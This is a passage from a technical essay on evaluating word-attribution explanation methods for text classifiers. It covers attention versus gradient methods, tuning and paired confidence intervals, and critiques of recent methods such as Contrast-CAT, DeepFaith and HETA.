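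Another problem is that the LSTM mixes information from the surrounding words into each hᵢ. A large weight on "film" may therefore reflect the word "superb" next to it.

### The dispute over LSTM classifiers

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

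Jain and Wallace computed Kendall's rank correlation between attention and two other rankings, leave-one-out and the absolute value of Gradient×Input. On seven datasets with two categories, the average correlation with attention was between 0.08 and 0.47 for Gradient×Input and between 0.05 and 0.44 for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out and Gradient×Input agreed better with each other than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and Gradient×Input rose to between 0.65 and 0.81.

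To test the other property, they changed only the attention weights of a trained classifier. In one negative film review, attention highlighted the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the classifier's output stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that such highlights are misleading, since "waste" and "was" can't both be mainly responsible for the output.

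Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran an erasure test inside the classifier. They set attention weights to zero one at a time, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and counted how many they had to remove before the classifier's answer changed. They tried four removal orders: by size of the weight, by the gradient of the output with respect to the weight, by the product of weight and gradient, and at random. Ordering by size often required fewer removals than random order. But for every model that mixed information between words, the gradient order required fewer removals than the size order at least 1.6 times as often as it required more. Ordering by the product often did slightly better still.

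The formula explains this result, because the gradient of the logit with respect to αᵢ is w · hᵢ, the factor that the attention weight leaves out. Multiplying the two gives the position's contribution to the logit. The gradient orders also had an advantage, because the test changes attention weights and the gradients measure the effect of such changes. Even so, the attention weights did badly at ranking the vectors hᵢ, which is easier than ranking the original words. But in models that did not mix words at all, they did about as well as the gradient or better.

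Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to the experiment in which Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights. They argued that the attention layer learned its weights together with the rest of the classifier, whereas no trained model had produced the substitute weights. They also pointed out that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. Substitute weights are also easy to find, since an average IMDB review has 179 weights and the classifier outputs a single number.

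"Attention is not not Explanation" suggests first checking whether a classifier needs its attention layer, because attention can't explain a classifier that doesn't need it. Training with equal attention weights lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on a diabetes dataset, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. Jain and Wallace found their lowest correlations on 20 Newsgroups, so those correlations are weak evidence about classifiers that depend on attention.

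Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that reads each word separately. On IMDB, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.863 with equal weights. It reached only 0.700 with weights from a model trained to imitate the LSTM's predictions while attending to different words. Attention weights therefore mark words useful for the task. But this doesn't prove that the LSTM relied on those words, just as EVAL-X could reward words that a classifier had ignored.

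Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to explain a model's output. Developers usually want to know which input words mattered. Gradient and word-removal methods cover the whole computation from input words to output, whereas attention weights describe one step in it. Computing the gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass, so using attention instead saves little effort. They also found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients as explanations.

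This is good advice about which explanation to use, but it is no reason to leave attention out of a comparison, since including it takes almost no extra work. It is a mistake, though, to include attention and leave out the gradient methods.

### Why agreement with another method is not a test

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing. But a low correlation between two rankings doesn't show which one is wrong. Both could be wrong, or each could correctly measure a different kind of importance.

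This test can lead researchers to reject the better method. In BERT, Gradient×Input often missed planted tokens that the gradient norm found, so a researcher who took Gradient×Input as the standard would have rejected the gradient norm.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, examined the test itself. They trained an LSTM classifier and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, three times each on five datasets. For 500 texts per dataset, they compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. For DistilBERT, they used a method called rollout to combine attention across layers. The table gives the average Kendall correlations for three of the datasets and omits SHAP.

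| Pair of methods | DistilBERT: IMDB | DistilBERT: SST-2 | DistilBERT: SNLI | LSTM: IMDB | LSTM: SST-2 | LSTM: SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
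| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

On film reviews with the LSTM, attention agreed less with the other methods than they did with each other, much as Jain and Wallace had found. With DistilBERT, hardly any two methods agreed. On four of the five datasets, attention agreed more with LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, on average, than those three agreed with each other. If low agreement proved that a method was unfaithful, all of these methods would be unfaithful.

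Some of the disagreement may come from poor settings. Neely and colleagues used padding as the reference input for integrated gradients, a choice that often did badly on BERT in the planted-token experiments. This is another reason not to treat another method's attributions as correct.

High agreement between explanation methods doesn't show that they are faithful either. On the LSTM's film reviews, integrated gradients had correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 with one version of SHAP, because that version is built on integrated gradients. Neely and colleagues cite several papers that presented rising agreement as a sign of more faithful attention, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

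Kendall's correlation is also a poor measure of what readers care about, because it gives the order of two unimportant words as much weight as the order of two important ones. In one film review, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but their average correlation was 0.01.

As an alternative, Neely and colleagues recommend having people check whether explanations match their intuition. That measures plausibility, so it can't replace the correlation as a test of faithfulness. Erasure and planted evidence are better tests because they examine the classifier itself.

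### From attention weights to word scores in a transformer

The standard BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head has its own table of weights. Each row of a table shows how one token's attention is divided among all the tokens in the text. To get one score per word from these 144 tables, a researcher has to choose which layers, heads and row to use and how to combine the weights. "Attention", like "gradient", can therefore refer to many different explanation methods.

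The simplest choice is the last-layer average, which averages the attention heads of the last layer and takes the row for the special token at the start of the text, because BERT classifiers usually compute their answer from that token's vector. But by the last layer, each vector mixes information from many words.

Rollout tries to trace the mixture back to the words:

1. In each layer, average the heads to get one table A.
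2. Replace A with M = (A + I) / 2, where I is the table that gives each token a weight of 1 on itself. This represents the residual connection.
3. Multiply the tables from the last layer to the first, and read off the start token's row.

Here is a two-layer example with three tokens: the start token, "superb" and "film". In the last layer, the start token's attention weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the last-layer average ranks "film" first. After step 2, these weights become 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25. Suppose step 2 gives the following table for the first layer:

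| Token in layer 1 | From start token | From "superb" | From "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "superb" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "film" | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Rollout adds up every route from a word to the final answer:

"superb": 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.40

"film": 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.225

The remaining 0.375 goes to the start token. Rollout ranks "superb" first because the first layer had already mixed much of the vector for "superb" into the vector for "film".

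But rollout still uses only the attention weights, so it ignores what the vectors contain and how the classifier uses them, and it gives the same scores for every category. It also assigns the residual connection a fixed half share, which is a guess. In the benchmark by Ali and colleagues, the repaired Gradient×Input beat rollout.

Gradient-weighted attention adds information about the output that attention weights alone lack. For a single attention layer, it multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, as Serrano and Smith did. For a whole transformer, one can do the same in each head using the gradient of the logit, keep the positive values, average the heads, and combine the layers as in rollout.

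*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) tested the single-layer version by removing words from the text, so the test did not favour gradients of attention weights as directly. They placed one of two types of attention layer on top of each of five kinds of network, including BERT, and averaged the results over five datasets. With one type of layer, they had to remove 44% of the words to change the network's answer when they ranked words by attention, and 32% when they used attention times gradient. With the other type, the figures were 60% and 41%.

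Their comparison with other methods is less convincing. They added learned scores for each word in the vocabulary to the classifier, then compared attention times gradient on this changed classifier with integrated gradients and two other methods on the original. Attention times gradient did best in 40 of 50 cases, but the classifiers differed as well as the methods, and the other methods usually did better on the changed classifier too. Integrated gradients also used a baseline of zeros, which is a poor choice for BERT. With one type of attention layer, it needed 43% of the words on IMDB with BERT, against 7% for attention times gradient. With the LSTM, the figures were 7% and 4%.

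DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues published in 2023, deals with the mixing directly. It keeps every token's vector as a sum of parts, one for each input word, and carries these parts through all the layers:

1. An attention layer mixes the parts using the attention weights.
2. Layer normalisation and the feed-forward layers rescale the parts. A nonlinear function has no unique split, so DecompX divides its output in proportion to the parts of its input.
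3. The final layers turn each part of the start token's vector into a contribution to each logit.

Suppose that in one attention layer, "superb" has a weight of 0.4 and adds 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 to the logit, while "film" has a weight of 0.6 and adds 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2. Both attention and attention times gradient rank "film" first. But if 1.8 of the 2.0 for "film" came from "superb" through mixing in earlier layers, the correct contributions are 0.6 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.68 for "superb" and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for "film". DecompX is designed to make this correction, and its scores are signed and depend on the category.

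More recent work on language models also treats raw attention weights with caution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies models told not to use a certain word. The average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.012 when the models obeyed and 0.011 when they failed. The paper calls attention a "routing" signal rather than a direct indicator of what information the model uses.

### What medical coding had missed

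Medical coding illustrates the risk of comparing only attention-based methods. Hospitals assign codes for diagnoses and procedures to patient records, and classifiers can suggest the codes. Staff then have to find the evidence for them in documents of up to thousands of words. Most earlier studies highlighted this evidence with attention weights. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) report in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* that none had measured faithfulness or compared these weights with other established methods.

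Joakim Edin, who also led the normalised AOPC study, and colleagues trained a transformer whose final attention layer computes separate weights for each code. The table shows averages over ten training runs on 61 test documents. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are relative falls in probability. The last column shows plausibility, measured as the overlap with evidence annotators marked.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Plausibility (F1, %) |
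|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| Rollout | 0.39 | 0.47 | 3.1 |
| Final-layer attention | 0.82 | 0.29 | 36.6 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.77 | 0.28 | 34.8 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.74 | 0.19 | 31.9 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.75 | 0.17 | 31.6 |
| AttInGrad | 0.86 | 0.22 | 41.5 |

Attention's results were more mixed when other methods were added to the comparison. It beat the gradient methods on comprehensiveness but was clearly worse on sufficiency. Rollout, which is supposed to improve on final-layer attention, did far worse on all three measures. Multiplying attention by its gradient didn't help here either, although it had in the earlier experiments.

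The paper's new method, AttInGrad, multiplies each token's attention weight by the L2 norm of gradient times input, so only tokens with high scores on both rank near the top. It had the best comprehensiveness and plausibility, but its sufficiency was slightly worse than that of the gradient methods. Its 0.04 lead over attention in comprehensiveness is no larger than the standard deviations across training runs, which were 0.04 for AttInGrad and 0.08 for attention. But AttInGrad also beat attention on both faithfulness measures with four other ways of training the classifier, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

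The results for attention varied between runs, so anyone who trained a single classifier could easily draw the wrong conclusion about it. For gradient times input, by contrast, the standard deviation of comprehensiveness was only 0.01. Edin and colleagues found that attention often gave high scores to punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits, and that its explanations were worse in runs where it did so more. These tokens made up 32.2% of the text but only 5.8% of the marked evidence. The researchers suspect that the network stores information about the surrounding words in these tokens, and that the location changes from run to run.

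Setting the scores of these tokens to zero raised attention's plausibility from 36.5% to 40.2%, still below AttInGrad's 41.5%. Filtering out these tokens therefore explains much, but not all, of AttInGrad's advantage in plausibility.

An earlier remedy trained the attention weights to match the marked evidence. This raised attention's plausibility to 42.2% but left that of gradient times input almost unchanged, at 32.0%. If the classifier had started to use better evidence, both methods should have improved. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mainly corrected the highlights rather than how the classifier chooses codes.

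LIME and KernelSHAP took about 45 minutes per document, so the researchers ran them on only one trained classifier and reported only their plausibility. They didn't test DecompX, although they suggest that methods like it may suit the task better. The results support using AttInGrad instead of raw attention, but they don't show that AttInGrad is the most faithful method available.

### The variants to include

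The right set depends on the classifier:

- **A classifier with one attention layer.** Include the raw weights and attention times gradient. Train a version with equal weights to check that the classifier needs the layer.
- **BERT and similar models.** Include the last-layer average and gradient-weighted attention, and add DecompX if its code supports the model. Rollout is optional, and beating it means little.
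- **Any new method that uses attention.** Include gradient-weighted attention, and also each ingredient separately. For AttInGrad, these are attention and the norm of gradient times input.

For every variant, the paper should name the layers, heads and row, and describe how it treats punctuation and special tokens. It should apply any filter to all the methods. Using several training runs is especially important for attention.

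If raw attention scores poorly, a paper can conclude that these weights ranked the words badly for this classifier on this test. Even that conclusion requires testing with more than one replacement operator, as attention's win rates in the ICE experiments showed. The score doesn't show that the attention layer is unimportant, because a classifier can depend on the layer even if the layer's weights rank the words badly. It also isn't evidence against DecompX or gradient-weighted attention, which use information that the raw weights lack.

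## Running the comparison and checking a published gain

After choosing the methods, the test and the replacement operators, a researcher must still decide how many settings to try, which texts to try them on, and how large a difference counts as a gain. Careless decisions can produce a gain as large as those papers report. It helps to make these decisions in a fixed order, before seeing any scores.

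### The order of work

1. Write down the classifier, the output to explain, the test, the replacement operators and the cut-offs. Name one score as the main result.
2. Divide texts that the classifier was not trained on into a tuning set and a test set.
3. List the methods and the settings to try for each.
4. Run every setting on the tuning set and keep the best one for each method.
5. Run the chosen settings once on the test set, together with a random ranking and a direct search.
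6. Repeat step 5 on classifiers trained from other random starts.
7. Report the difference between the new method and each rival, with an interval.

The first step prevents researchers from choosing among results. Two operators, five cut-offs and two scores give 20 combinations, and a new method that is no better than its rival will probably win some of them. A paper can report all 20, as long as it identifies the one chosen in advance.

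The tuning set is easy to assemble because an erasure test on the classifier's predicted answer needs no labels. Any unused texts of the same kind will do.

### Tuning every method equally

Researchers have usually tried many versions of a new method before publishing it, but they often try only one setting for each competing method. Equal tuning means trying a similar number of settings for every method, or using a similar amount of computation on each, and choosing among the settings by the same score on the same texts. Design choices in the new method, such as which layers it uses or where it places a threshold, also count as settings.

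The grid that Bastings and colleagues used shows that this is feasible. It has six versions of the plain gradient (logit or probability, each with the L1 norm, the L2 norm or the mean), two of Gradient×Input and eight of integrated gradients. Most run in seconds or less per text.

When a method with many settings is tuned on an erasure score, it can adapt to the oddities of one erasure operator. One alternative is to choose the settings on a classifier of the same type with a planted shortcut, where the right answer is known, and then run the erasure test on the ordinary classifier. But planted tokens are easier to find than most real evidence, so the best settings for one classifier may not be best for the other. If the two ways of tuning lead to different settings, both are worth reporting.

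### Matching the computation

For a review of 200 words, the gradient norm needs one forward and one backward pass. Occlusion needs 201 forward passes, LIME with 1,000 copies needs 1,000, and integrated gradients with 100 steps needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so integrated gradients takes about as long as 300 forward passes.

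One solution is to give every method the same compute budget, as Hase and colleagues did. Some methods cannot use the extra passes, since a second gradient of the same output is identical to the first. In that case the paper should report the number of passes beside each score, so that readers can see how much the other methods gained from extra computation.

A method that trains its own network needs a lot of compute at the start but little for each text. If training takes two million passes and then saves 1,000 passes per text, it takes 2,000 texts to make up for the training. The paper should report the compute used for training and for each text.

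### Paired intervals

Some texts give every method a high score and others give every method a low one. If we compare two averages as though they came from different texts, this variation hides the difference between the methods. A paired comparison removes it:

1. For each text, subtract the rival's score from the new method's score.
2. Compute the mean and the standard deviation s of these n differences.
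3. Report the mean ± 1.96 × s / √n, which is the 95% interval.

A bootstrap is safer for small or very uneven samples. It repeatedly draws n texts with replacement and records how much the mean difference varies across these draws.

### An invented example

The numbers below are made up. A paper introduces a new explanation method and measures comprehensiveness on one classifier. The last column shows each ranking's score on a scale where the random ranking is 0% and the search is 100%.

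| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Position between the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.20 | 0% |
| Gradient, badly configured | 0.30 | 25% |
| Gradient, well configured | 0.42 | 55% |
| New method | 0.45 | 63% |
| Direct search | 0.60 | 100% |

If the paper compares the new method only with the badly configured gradient, it can report a gain of 0.15, or 50%. Against the well configured gradient, the gain is 0.03, or 7%. The other 0.12, four-fifths of the reported gain, comes from a poor setting in the gradient baseline.

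Suppose the test set has 500 texts and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is 0.30 / √500 = 0.0134, and the 95% interval for the gain of 0.03 is 0.03 ± 0.026, or 0.004 to 0.056. The gain is probably real for this classifier, but it could be tiny. With 100 texts, the interval would be ± 0.059, which includes zero, so the result would be inconclusive.

If we ignore the pairing and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, the interval becomes ± 0.043 and includes zero.

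Suppose the authors tried 20 settings of the new method on the test set and reported the best. Even if all 20 are equally good, one will look best by luck. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, or 1.87 × 0.0134 = 0.025 here. Luck alone could account for most of the gain of 0.03. The interval does not correct for this, because it is calculated as if the winning setting were the only one tried.

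The figure of 0.025 assumes that the errors of the 20 settings are independent. Versions of one method usually rank the same texts similarly, so their errors are correlated and the advantage is smaller. With a correlation of 0.75, the advantage would be about 0.0125. Choosing the setting on a separate tuning set removes this advantage.

The interval also covers only one trained classifier. Suppose the authors train five classifiers from different random starts and find gains of 0.05, 0.01, 0.04, −0.01 and 0.06. The mean is still 0.03. With five values, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from −0.006 to 0.066. The authors could then say that the method did better on the first classifier, but not that it does better on classifiers trained this way. More texts per classifier would not help much, because the variation between training runs would remain.

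### Settings that a toolkit chooses

Researchers usually run explanation methods from a toolkit, which fills in a default for any setting they don't choose. Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods, uses zeros as the reference input for integrated gradients and takes 50 steps unless the user specifies otherwise. It defaults to 50 copies of the input for LIME and 25 for KernelSHAP, which is far too few for a long review.

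Changing one setting can make a good method fail. Captum's function for plain gradients returns one number for each dimension of the embedding and takes absolute values by default. Averaging these numbers for each word ranks the words by the L1 norm, which works well for BERT. If the user turns off absolute values to get signed scores, the same average becomes the signed mean, which fails for BERT. Either version could appear in a paper as "Saliency (Captum)".

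Toolkits built for text add further decisions. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) runs eight attribution methods on a text classifier and scores them on faithfulness, plausibility and complexity. It is built partly on Captum and on ferret, an earlier toolkit with five attribution methods. The framework makes it easy to include several gradient methods, but the paper does not give the reference input, the number of steps or the rule for reducing a vector to one score. The eight methods include neither attention nor a random ranking, so a user who wants those has to add them.

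The framework also fixes the choice of test to soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency, because Dhaini and colleagues consider them more accurate than removing whole words. But experiments by Zhao and Aletras showed that the soft tests are also weak evidence for ranking methods. In a case study on film reviews, DeepLIFT got the best faithfulness scores overall. Without a row for a random baseline or the missing settings, readers can't tell how much that result means.

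The same questions apply to Ferret, and the answers may differ between versions of a toolkit. A paper should state the version and list the settings, including defaults.

### A reporting checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions. The table applies it to an invented case, integrated gradients on a BERT classifier for film reviews.

| Item | What the paper might report |
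|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | BERT trained on film reviews; the logit of the predicted class |
| 2. Features and display | Tokens; signed scores, with word pieces added up into words |
| 3. Reference input | Mask tokens, with the special tokens left in place |
| 4. Meaning of a missing word | Its embedding is replaced by that of the mask token |
| 5. Path or sampling | Straight line with 100 steps |
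| 6. Mathematical guarantees | Scores add up to f(x) − f(b), apart from numerical error |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | Error in that sum; training seeds; variation between runs |
| 8. Sanity check | Overlap with explanations of a randomised classifier |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Comprehensiveness with two operators; change in scores after a small change to the input |
| 10. Known failures | Results depend on the reference input; points on the path are not real texts |

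The second item is easy to overlook. It includes whether the authors took absolute values, rescaled the scores or cut off the small ones before displaying them.

Before concluding that two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey also recommend confirming that both explain the same output for the same units of text, then comparing how they define a missing word, and then measuring each method's numerical error against a run with a larger budget. This also helps before claiming that one method beats another. If LIME's score rises when it gets ten times as many copies, the original comparison used a LIME estimate that had not converged.

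The checklist describes one attribution well, but it doesn't cover which competing methods a paper included or how they were tuned. A paper could complete all ten items for every method and still compare a carefully tuned new method with competitors run on weak settings. A comparison needs three more items: the strong competing methods that were left out and why, the settings tried for each method and the texts used to choose among them, and the paired interval for the main result.

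### When the rival was the signed mean

In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues proposed detecting artifacts in training data by combining word attributions with methods that trace a prediction to training examples. According to Bastings and colleagues, Pezeshkpour's group used the signed mean for its gradient attributions.

That version missed most of the planted tokens that the gradient norm found in BERT, so a poor result for it is weak evidence that gradient attributions cannot find such artifacts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues were following a published study, and the mistake was easy to make because averages with and without signs are both called "gradient". Their idea of using training examples may still be good, but its advantage over word attributions needs to be remeasured with the norm.

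### Contrast-CAT

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, propose an attribution for transformers based on activations, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. The method works as follows:

1. Choose 30 reference texts to which the classifier gives a score below 0.001 for the class being explained.
2. For each reference text, subtract its activations from those of the real text, layer by layer.
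3. Multiply each difference by the gradient and by the average attention to the token, then add up the layers. This gives 30 attributions.
4. Test each attribution by removing its top-ranked tokens one at a time and recording the average fall in probability.
5. Discard the attributions whose fall is below a threshold, set at one standard deviation above the mean, and average the rest.

The main table for BERT includes eleven rival methods: five based on attention, three on layer-wise relevance propagation and three on activations. That is a wider selection than many papers offer, but it omits the gradient norm, Gradient×Input at the input embeddings, integrated gradients, LIME and a random ranking. For the other four models, the paper includes at most five rivals, all based on attention or activations. On Llama-2, raw attention and rollout have identical scores on every dataset, which leaves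 only three distinct rivals.

The next table averages the BERT results over Amazon, Yelp, SST2 and IMDB reviews. Each number summarises the fall in probability over cut-offs from 10% to 90%.

| Ranking | Top-ranked tokens removed first (higher is better) | Lowest-ranked tokens removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.389 | 0.158 |
| AttCAT | 0.526 | 0.116 |
| TIS | 0.534 | 0.143 |
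| Attention times its gradient | 0.071 | 0.689 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.696 | 0.075 |

The two scores for attention times its gradient are close to Contrast-CAT's in swapped order, so it looks like the worst method. Removing the lowest-ranked tokens first is the same as reversing the ranking and removing the highest-ranked first. Reversing the method's ranking would therefore swap its scores to 0.689 and 0.071, slightly behind Contrast-CAT on the first test and slightly ahead on the second.

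The obvious possible cause is a sign error, such as taking the gradient for the other class. Only the code could confirm that, and any decision to reverse the ranking should be based on tuning texts, not test scores. Still, an uninformative method would have similar scores in both columns. Including a random ranking in the table would have shown that this rival was far below chance. On AG News, which has four classes, Contrast-CAT would still lead the reversed ranking, 0.434 to 0.379.

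The filter in steps 4 and 5 is another reason for caution. It selects attributions by how well they do on a deletion test of the text being explained, and Han and colleagues then evaluate the method with a similar deletion test. In their results without the filter, the average score drops from 0.696 to 0.556, and the lead over TIS shrinks from 0.162 to 0.022. Most of the published gain therefore comes from the filter, and little from the contrast between activations.

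Contrast-CAT runs the classifier on altered texts, which is acceptable (LIME does so too) but makes it partly a search method. For a sentence of 20 tokens, testing 30 attributions takes about 600 runs of the classifier, enough for a small beam search. A fair comparison would include LIME and a search method, each with the same number of runs. It would also apply the same filter to a competing method, for example by computing integrated gradients from 30 reference texts and keeping the best attributions. The paper shows that Contrast-CAT does well on erasure tests and runs about ten times as fast as TIS (2.1 seconds per sentence against 22.7), but not that it beats well configured gradient methods.

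### DeepFaith

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network, the explainer, to produce attributions in a single pass. For text classifiers, it collects explanations from eight existing methods, removes near-duplicates, and discards any explanation that falls in roughly the lowest fifth on any of ten faithfulness metrics. The explainer first learns to imitate the remaining explanations. Later in training, a second objective dominates. It rewards attributions whose sums over sets of words correlate with the drop in the classifier's output when those words are removed.

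DeepFaith uses ten metrics to select its training examples, and its second objective has the same form as the correlation-based metrics among them. The paper then evaluates the explainer on the same ten metrics. This is a legitimate way to build an explainer, but a win on those metrics is expected, as it is with direct search.

Guo and colleagues also need to describe in more detail how they split the data into training and test sets. They split pairs of texts and explanations, and one text can have several surviving explanations, so the same text can appear in both sets unless all its pairs stay together.

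Despite its training, the explainer does not clearly outperform the other methods on every text task. The paper ranks nine methods on each metric and averages the ranks, so a lower average is better.

| Task | DeepFaith | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | 2.3 | 3.3 (integrated gradients) |
| IMDB, transformer | 2.1 | 3.6 (occlusion) |
| AG News, LSTM | 2.9 | 2.9 (occlusion and Gradient SHAP) |
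| AG News, transformer | 2.7 | 2.7 (occlusion) |

Occlusion beats DeepFaith on six of the ten metrics in both AG News tasks. With the transformer, removing the top-ranked words lowers the output by an average of 0.787 for occlusion and 0.663 for DeepFaith. The average rank doesn't show this because occlusion ranks low on a few other metrics.

LIME and KernelSHAP, the word-removal methods that rely on sampling, were very unlikely to perform well because they used only ten altered copies of each text, with maximum input lengths ranging from 128 to 500 tokens. Integrated gradients used a baseline of zeros and 20 steps. On AG News with the transformer, the scores for integrated gradients match those for the plain gradient to three decimals on nine of the ten metrics. Two different formulas rarely agree so closely, so there may be a mistake in the code or the table.

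The tables contain other inconsistencies. The appendix lists identical results for two image tasks. It also gives DeepFaith's deletion score for AG News with the LSTM as 0.197 in one table and 0.297 in another. With the higher value, DeepFaith's average rank would be 3.0 and it would lose its tie for first place.

Guo and colleagues support the method with a theorem that one explanation can be optimal on all ten metrics at once. The proof assumes that an explanation exists whose summed attributions put every set of words in the right order. No such explanation exists for the earlier review, in which "warm" adds 0.4 to the classifier's score and either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough to add 0.6. Removing "warm" alone lowers the score more than removing "brilliant" alone, so "warm" must get the higher attribution. But removing "superb" and "brilliant" lowers it more than removing "superb"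 and "warm", so "brilliant" must get the higher attribution.

DeepFaith's main strength is its speed. For the AG News transformer, it takes 0.43 milliseconds per text, compared with 26 for occlusion and 112 for LIME. It roughly matches occlusion in a sixtieth of the time, so it may be worth training for someone who has to explain millions of texts.

### HETA

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for explaining which earlier tokens led a language model to its next word. The task differs from text classification, but the choice of methods to compare it with raises the same questions. For each token, HETA adds the curvature of the output at the token's embedding to the change in the model's predictions when the token is masked. It then multiplies the sum by a measure of how much information flows from that token to the predicted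 word through the attention layers.

The paper's main tables include nine competing methods. Integrated gradients is the only plain gradient method among them, and the main text gives neither its reference input nor its number of steps. The tables omit Gradient×Input, which the paper discusses as a limited method, as well as the gradient norm and AttnLRP. For language models, omitting AttnLRP is more serious than omitting the other two.

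Pramanik and colleagues write that a method called ReAgent consistently ranks second. In their results, integrated gradients beats ReAgent on five of six scores with GPT-J, and on five of six with Phi-3. With Llama-3.1, integrated gradients drops to between 0.10 and 0.15 on five of the six. Such a sharp change between models is a reason to check the settings before blaming the method.

On one dataset with GPT-J, HETA gets 10.3 on a form of soft comprehensiveness, while the best rival gets 2.05. Soft tests depend on the size of the scores each method assigns, so readers need to know whether all methods' scores were rescaled in the same way.

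A second test joins an irrelevant story to a passage that contains the answer to a question. The score is the attribution on the relevant passage minus the attribution on the story. According to the paper, the attributions in each text add up to 1 and HETA's are never negative. HETA's score therefore cannot exceed 1, but its reported scores are between 4.25 and 5.10. These scores must come from something other than the printed formula, and the size of HETA's lead has no clear meaning without an explanation of how they were computed. The caption also refers to tokens annotated by humans, although two language models made the annotations.

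The argument against integrated gradients is also weaker than it looks. Pramanik and colleagues construct a function for which integrated gradients gives every feature a score of zero, even though larger inputs would change the output. But integrated gradients explains the difference in output between the real input and a reference input, and in their example both outputs are zero. The example shows that the reference input was a poor choice for studying the effect of larger inputs.

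In HETA's favour, the paper tests four models, repeats its runs and measures what each component adds. Masking and curvature may well contain information that a single gradient misses, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it a well-configured AttnLRP would have found.

### Simple rivals in neighbouring fields

Research on the inside of language models has had a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use these features to detect concepts in a text or to steer the model towards them. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. For steering, writing an instruction in the prompt worked best. For detecting concepts, the difference in means did well. This method subtracts the average internal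 vector of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task, which a comparison among autoencoders alone would not have shown.

Asking a language model which words led to its answer takes one more query, whereas LIME may take a thousand. If LIME scores higher on an erasure test, a user still needs to know how much higher, and whether a gradient method, which needs little compute, would have scored as well. The comparison should also erase the same number of words for each method, because erasing two words is a different test from erasing ten.

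### Questions to put to a paper

1. Which strong rivals are missing? For BERT, look first for the gradient norm and LIME. For a language model, look for AttnLRP.
2. Could you rerun each rival from the description? If the paper says only "gradient" or "integrated gradients", treat the result as applying to an unknown version.
3. How many settings did the new method get, and how many did each rival get?
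4. On which texts did the authors choose the settings? If they used the test set, part of the gain may be luck.
5. Did the method use the test's own metric in its training, filtering or tuning? If so, look for a result on a test that it did not optimise.
6. Is there a random ranking, and does any rival score below it? A score far below chance may mean a reversed sign.
7. How close does direct search get to the new method's score, or how far above it? A gain near the upper limit means something different from one near chance.
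8. Does the lead hold with a second replacement operator?
9. How many passes through the classifier did each method use?
10. Which component produces the gain, and could a rival use it as well?
11. Is there a paired interval, and how many times did the authors train the classifier?
12. Do the numbers fit their definitions, and do the tables agree with each other and with the text?
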